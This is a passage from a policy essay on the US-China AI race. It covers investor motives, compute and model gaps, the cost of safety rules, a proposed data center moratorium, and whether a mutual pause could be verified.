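The critics have funders too. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks. The foundation, then called Open Philanthropy, also funded two research groups that, by the article's own account, seem to have influenced the Biden administration's restrictions on China's access to chips. Readers who dismiss Luckey because of his contracts would have to dismiss this article as well. It is better to check the article's evidence, such as its observation that China's "AI Plus" plan never mentions artificial general intelligence. China's latest five-year plan does mention it, but only as something to explore.

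Investors may also have put money into defense because they already believed in the threat. Founders Fund first backed Anduril in 2017, six years before the open letter, so that investment can't have been a response to the calls for a pause. The article accepts that some advocates are sincere. But even an investment based on a sincere belief can give the investor a financial reason to keep believing it.

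Founders Fund's stakes in AI companies strengthen the charge as it applies to a pause but weaken it as it applies to safety rules. The firm co-led a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic, which Anthropic (2026) announced on February 12. The Information's *Founders Fund Shifts From Caution to Concentrated Bets on AI* lists OpenAI and Crusoe, which builds data centers, among the firm's biggest AI investments. A pause would hurt these companies much more directly than Anduril, because investors value them partly for models they haven't trained yet. Critics who look only at the firm's weapons business miss its clearest reason to oppose a pause. Safety rules are a less obvious threat, since large developers can afford to comply and might gain if smaller competitors can't.

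On the other hand, Anthropic's founders say they put safety first, and people around Founders Fund have not protected the company. Pirate Wires mocked Anthropic twelve days after the funding announcement. Luckey then supported a severe penalty against a company his own investor had a stake in. Neither would be likely if the firm's investments dictated everyone's opinions, although its interest in Anduril may have mattered more.

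Asking race advocates about a mutual pause is a better way to separate the motives. An investor who wants to protect OpenAI and Anthropic has reason to oppose any long pause, whether or not China joins. Someone who worries only about China could accept a mutual pause that inspectors verified. Marc Andreessen, whose firm co-led Anduril's funding round in May 2026, has arguments against both a pause with China and a pause without it. But he dismisses the danger, so he would see no point in either one even if he had no money at stake.

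## Would safety rules or a construction halt cost America its lead?

By late 2026, the United States had seven to nine times as much computing power for AI as China, but its best public models were only about two to nine months ahead. A policy that slows American developers could reduce either lead, and the lead in models would disappear much sooner.

### The gap in late 2026

American buyers have acquired 72 percent of the world's new AI compute since 2022, and 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI reported in 何's *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (2026). China has about 18 percent of the chips but only about 10 percent of the performance, because it depends on weaker chips and export controls limit what it can buy. Epoch worked mainly from customs records, since companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. That method could miss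 chips later smuggled into China.

Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of China's showpieces, has about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world, according to *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier, 2026). Stanford's 2026 AI Index put private investment in American AI at $285.9 billion (Caixin Global, 2026), although private investment figures leave out Chinese government spending. The same index found a gap of only 2.7 percent between the best American and Chinese models.

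Estimates of the gap in months vary more:

| Date | What the estimate compares | How far Chinese models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2023 | Epoch AI's index of general ability | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4, in US government tests | About 8 months |
| July 2026 | Two open models, in British government hacking tests | 4 to 7 months |
| November 4, 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, on the day anyone could download it | 64 days |
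| December 3, 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro again | 93 days |

Epoch AI found that every frontier model since 2023 had been American. The US government's CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 was eight months behind the American frontier (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the leading American models in one set of coding tests and undercut the common estimate that China was six to 12 months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The British hacking tests had shown a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, according to Import AI (2026).

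The two most recent figures come from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which looked up how long ago a public American model had first matched Kimi's score. The gap grew by 29 days in 29 days because no better open model came out, so any single figure depends on its date. Raschka also points out that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models. Dan Wang, writing in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* on November 12, still put the American lead at six to nine months.

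Chinese developers have narrowed the gap with much less compute, partly by using it more efficiently. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening* that federal agencies have also accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, though analysts say copying isn't the only reason the gap has narrowed. To the extent that copying explains Chinese developers' progress, they would find it harder to pass the Americans than to follow them.

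### What safety rules would cost

In his November 2025 essay for Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimated how much rules such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act would reduce America's lead. He started with a tenfold American advantage in compute, which he considered equal to a lead of one to two years.

He then estimated the cost of testing a model for dangerous abilities. Two nonprofits that do this work, METR and Apollo Research, spend about $5 million and $15 million a year by his guess. He allowed $25 million for a company such as OpenAI, which pays higher salaries, and expected GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train. At the low end of that range, testing would add 0.1 percent to the training cost.

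People at AI laboratories told Alexander that most of the burden would come from complexity, staffing and delay, and suggested a total ten times higher, or 1 percent. He added perhaps another 1 percent for external safety audits and chip location checks, which he expects campaigners to request next. With the combined 2 percent, an American company that could have trained a model ten times bigger than China's best could train one about 9.8 times bigger (10 ÷ 1.02).

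His figures also allow a rough estimate of the time lost. If ten times the compute is worth a lead of 12 to 24 months, and every doubling of compute adds an equal amount of time, then a 2 percent cost shortens the lead by log 1.02 ÷ log 10, which is a little under 1 percent, or three to six days.

Alexander considers that he may be wrong by a factor of ten and that there may be ten such burdens. Ten burdens of 10 percent each would multiply the cost of training by 2.6 and, by the same formula, use up five to ten months, which could be the whole American lead. His estimate is therefore a good answer to the claim that the present bills would make America lose the race, but a weaker one to the fear of a long series of such bills.

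He also thinks some other rules could do real damage, such as Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which requires schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI in decisions to assess it every year for discrimination. He argues that rules like this discourage people from using AI at all, and that China hopes to win by putting slightly worse models to work in factories, schools and drones. Safety rules, by contrast, mostly affect a few very large developers.

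Chip exports matter far more in Alexander's account. He cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of how much compute each country would add in 2026. Without smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much as China. It would add ten times as much with smuggling at the usual rate, and only about twice as much if the government allowed sales of advanced chips to China. On the logarithmic scale used above, a fall from ten to two is about 80 times as large as a fall from ten to 9.8. Alexander complains that David Sacks opposed safety rules because of the race while working to loosen the limits on chip sales. Sacks could answer that Chinese dependence on American chips is an advantage too, but Alexander thinks China would buy the chips and keep developing its own.

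Safety rules might even help the United States a little. SB 53 requires large developers to report how they protect unreleased models from theft, and better protection would make it harder for Chinese spies to steal them. Alexander also argues that modest rules now could prevent a small disaster that would frighten Congress into passing much harsher ones.

### Krishnan's objections

The blogger Rohit Krishnan replied on Strange Loop Canon that a company can't keep safety work separate from its other work. Evaluators need meetings, approvals and other people's time, and this "coordination friction" slows the whole organization. He also wondered whether the brilliant 22-year-olds that labs want to hire would put up with more compliance work.

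Alexander answered that he had already multiplied the monetary cost by ten to account for friction, so adding more would count it twice. Krishnan accepted 1 to 2 percent as an insider's estimate of the extra cost, but said Alexander was treating friction as a tax when it is "a structural limit on velocity".

The difference matters because a slower pace shrinks the lead further every year. If American laboratories worked at 95 percent of their former speed while Chinese ones carried on as before, the Americans would lose about 0.6 months of lead a year, and a seven-month lead would last almost 12 years. At 80 percent, it would last less than three years. Krishnan's objection therefore holds only if the slowdown is both large and lasting, and he gives no measurement of its size or duration. Alexander's multiplier comes from a few conversations, so it isn't a measurement either.

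A commenter on Krishnan's post said that the leading laboratories already do almost everything on Alexander's list voluntarily, so a law would add less burden but also less safety. Another reader, who knows many AI researchers, doubted that rules would drive away talent, because most researchers want to build the technology with some care.

Krishnan had also run an informal simulation with a language model, in which regulation came out 1.5 percent worse. Alexander asked whether a world where rules slow the United States slightly counted as much against regulation as a world where AI kills everyone counted in favor of it. He compared cutting rules for a 1 to 2 percent speedup to "picking up pennies in front of a steamroller". Krishnan replied that the comparison holds only if the particular rules make the catastrophe less likely, and he doubted that these would. Krishnan has the stronger argument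 on that point, because even a rule that slows the United States very little needs some benefit, and Alexander spends much more of his essay on the slowdown than on the benefit.

### The data center moratorium

In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a much more drastic measure. Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers anywhere in the United States. This would freeze the supply of compute, but it would not be a full unilateral pause, because laboratories could keep training models in existing centers.

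The freeze has no end date. It would last until Congress passed laws that require government approval of AI products before their release, give workers a share of the gains from AI, and prevent job losses. The laws would also have to keep new data centers from raising electricity bills or harming the environment, give local communities a veto, require construction to create union jobs, and bar subsidies. One of the new laws would have to expressly end the freeze.

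Sanders's bill addresses other countries by banning exports of computing hardware for AI data centers, or for training and running AI at scale, to any country without comparable laws. As written, the ban would cover China and probably most American allies. The bill cites Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei as support, but both would slow down only if other countries did too, while the bill's construction freeze would begin whether or not anyone else stopped.

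Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, objected that a moratorium would help China. Solana posted about opposition to data centers that August, but searches found no statement by him connecting this bill with China.

Fetterman's objection has some merit because compute is America's biggest advantage, and the bill would stop the country from adding more. If the United States stayed at eight times China's current compute and China doubled its own every year, China would catch up in three years. If China grew by half each year, it would take about five. These growth rates are made up, and a strict export ban would presumably slow China down. But Congress could easily take three years to pass everything on Sanders's list, and it might never do so.

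Nat Purser, who works on AI policy at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, supports stronger regulation of AI but criticized the bill in Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*. She argued that data centers are much harder to contain than nuclear weapons, which need rare materials. A data center needs land, electricity, cooling, fiber and chips, and only the chips are easy to control. When Singapore paused new data centers between 2019 and 2022, companies built them elsewhere in the region.

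The export ban is supposed to prevent that. Purser objects that it would use up America's influence over the chip supply on getting other countries to adopt American labor and environmental policies, many of which have nothing to do with AI safety. She says export controls also push countries such as China to make their own chips in the long run. She would rather use that influence to negotiate about safety.

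She also thinks the definition of an AI data center is too broad. It includes sites above 20 megawatts with the dense racks or liquid cooling that ordinary cloud services use, and AI made up only about a quarter of data center work in 2025. Finally, she objects that the bill doesn't specify how anyone would use the extra time. She wants Congress to fund a safety institute with the power to test frontier models, protect whistleblowers and tighten chip controls. One reader defended the bill as a way to unite people worried about jobs and electricity with people worried about catastrophe, which may be good politics but doesn't address Fetterman's argument.

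### Why the length of a halt matters

A halt to all advanced training would use up America's lead much faster than a halt to construction. Epoch AI puts that lead at seven months on average. Rules that slowed American work by 1 percent would shorten it by fewer than four days a year. A complete halt to training would shorten it by a day every day, so China would catch up after seven months and be 11 months ahead after 18. With the 93-day gap that Raschka measured in December, China would catch up in about three months.

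The calculation ignores any slowdown in China from having no American models to copy, and it looks only at models. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the main American advantage is compute, which he puts at nine to one. As AI gets better at research, he argues, a country with more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once, so it could recover lost time quickly. He says this might not work if China pooled its compute while American companies kept theirs separate, or if export controls failed. His argument supports a short slowdown in training, but it is also a reason to keep building data centers.

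On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

By this estimate, more than nine-tenths of the six-week delay makes no difference to when dangerous AI arrives. That is plausible, since Anthropic's smaller experiments continue and other companies can keep training. The estimate comes from a model and doesn't measure the American lead over China, but it suggests one company can wait a few weeks without reducing that lead much. It also means the delay gives the rest of the world almost no extra time to prepare, so the delay's value depends on what Anthropic does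 with the six weeks.

### Is China racing toward superintelligence?

Alvin Graylin doubts that China is prioritizing superintelligence, mainly because its policy concentrates on putting AI to use in industry. Alexander reaches a similar conclusion from China's chip policy. The government gives AI compute less support than he would expect if superintelligence were a priority. According to rumors he cites, it also makes Chinese AI companies use domestic chips even when better foreign ones are available. Requiring Chinese chips might benefit China in ten years, but it makes little sense for a government that expects superintelligence in five.

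Krishnan replied that the Communist Party doesn't have to believe in superintelligence if the people building Chinese models do, and he named DeepSeek and Alibaba. He also thinks China shows how seriously it takes the competition by accepting worse chips now to be independent later. A government that cares only about factories could still end up with a superintelligence that one of its companies built. But a company without the state's full support has to compete with American laboratories that have several times as much compute.

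### Would China keep a mutual pause?

China and the United States have both expressed concern about the risks of AI, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI, China closes the technology* (2026). But expressing concern doesn't commit China to anything, and China has a reason to refuse a treaty. A mutual pause would preserve the American lead, so Chinese leaders might see it as an attempt to keep them in second place. An American negotiator could reply that without a treaty, the United States will keep adding compute faster than China does, so China may fall further behind.

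If China signed, inspectors would have to find any large secret training run. The size of the buildings would help somewhat, and Epoch AI's estimate for Horinger shows that outsiders can learn something about a major Chinese site. But a chip count doesn't reveal whether the chips are training a new model or running an old one. Detection also gets harder every year, because efficiency gains let a smaller, better hidden site do the same work.

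A treaty could survive some cheating if inspectors caught it quickly enough. If the United States had a seven-month lead and discovered a secret program after three months, it would still be about four months ahead. The same delay would erase a three-month lead. The United States can therefore take this risk more safely while its lead is large.

### What would the winner do next?

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, has asked what the winner of the race is supposed to do next. Suppose an American company built superintelligence in June and a Chinese company was on course to do so in December. If the United States did nothing, China would have its own superintelligence by the end of the year. The United States could try to stop the Chinese program by sabotage or force, but that would mean attacking a nuclear power, a risk Solana rejected when Yudkowsky proposed taking it.

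A commenter on Krishnan's post argued that when AI improves itself, a rival would still be only a few months behind even if the leader's system were a million times more capable for a while. If the rival's system improved faster, the rival would eventually win. The commenter made an exception for a leader that stops others from following, for example by buying up all the chips.

If Leopold Aschenbrenner is right about the military value of superintelligence, a lead of a few months would be enough to disarm a rival or dictate terms to it. That would answer Branwen's question, but only if the American government were willing to use that power and the AI reliably obeyed the government. A gentler answer is that the leader could use those months to slow down and make its system safe before a rival caught up. But the United States would then be slowing down while China continued, which people who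 make the race argument usually say it must never do.
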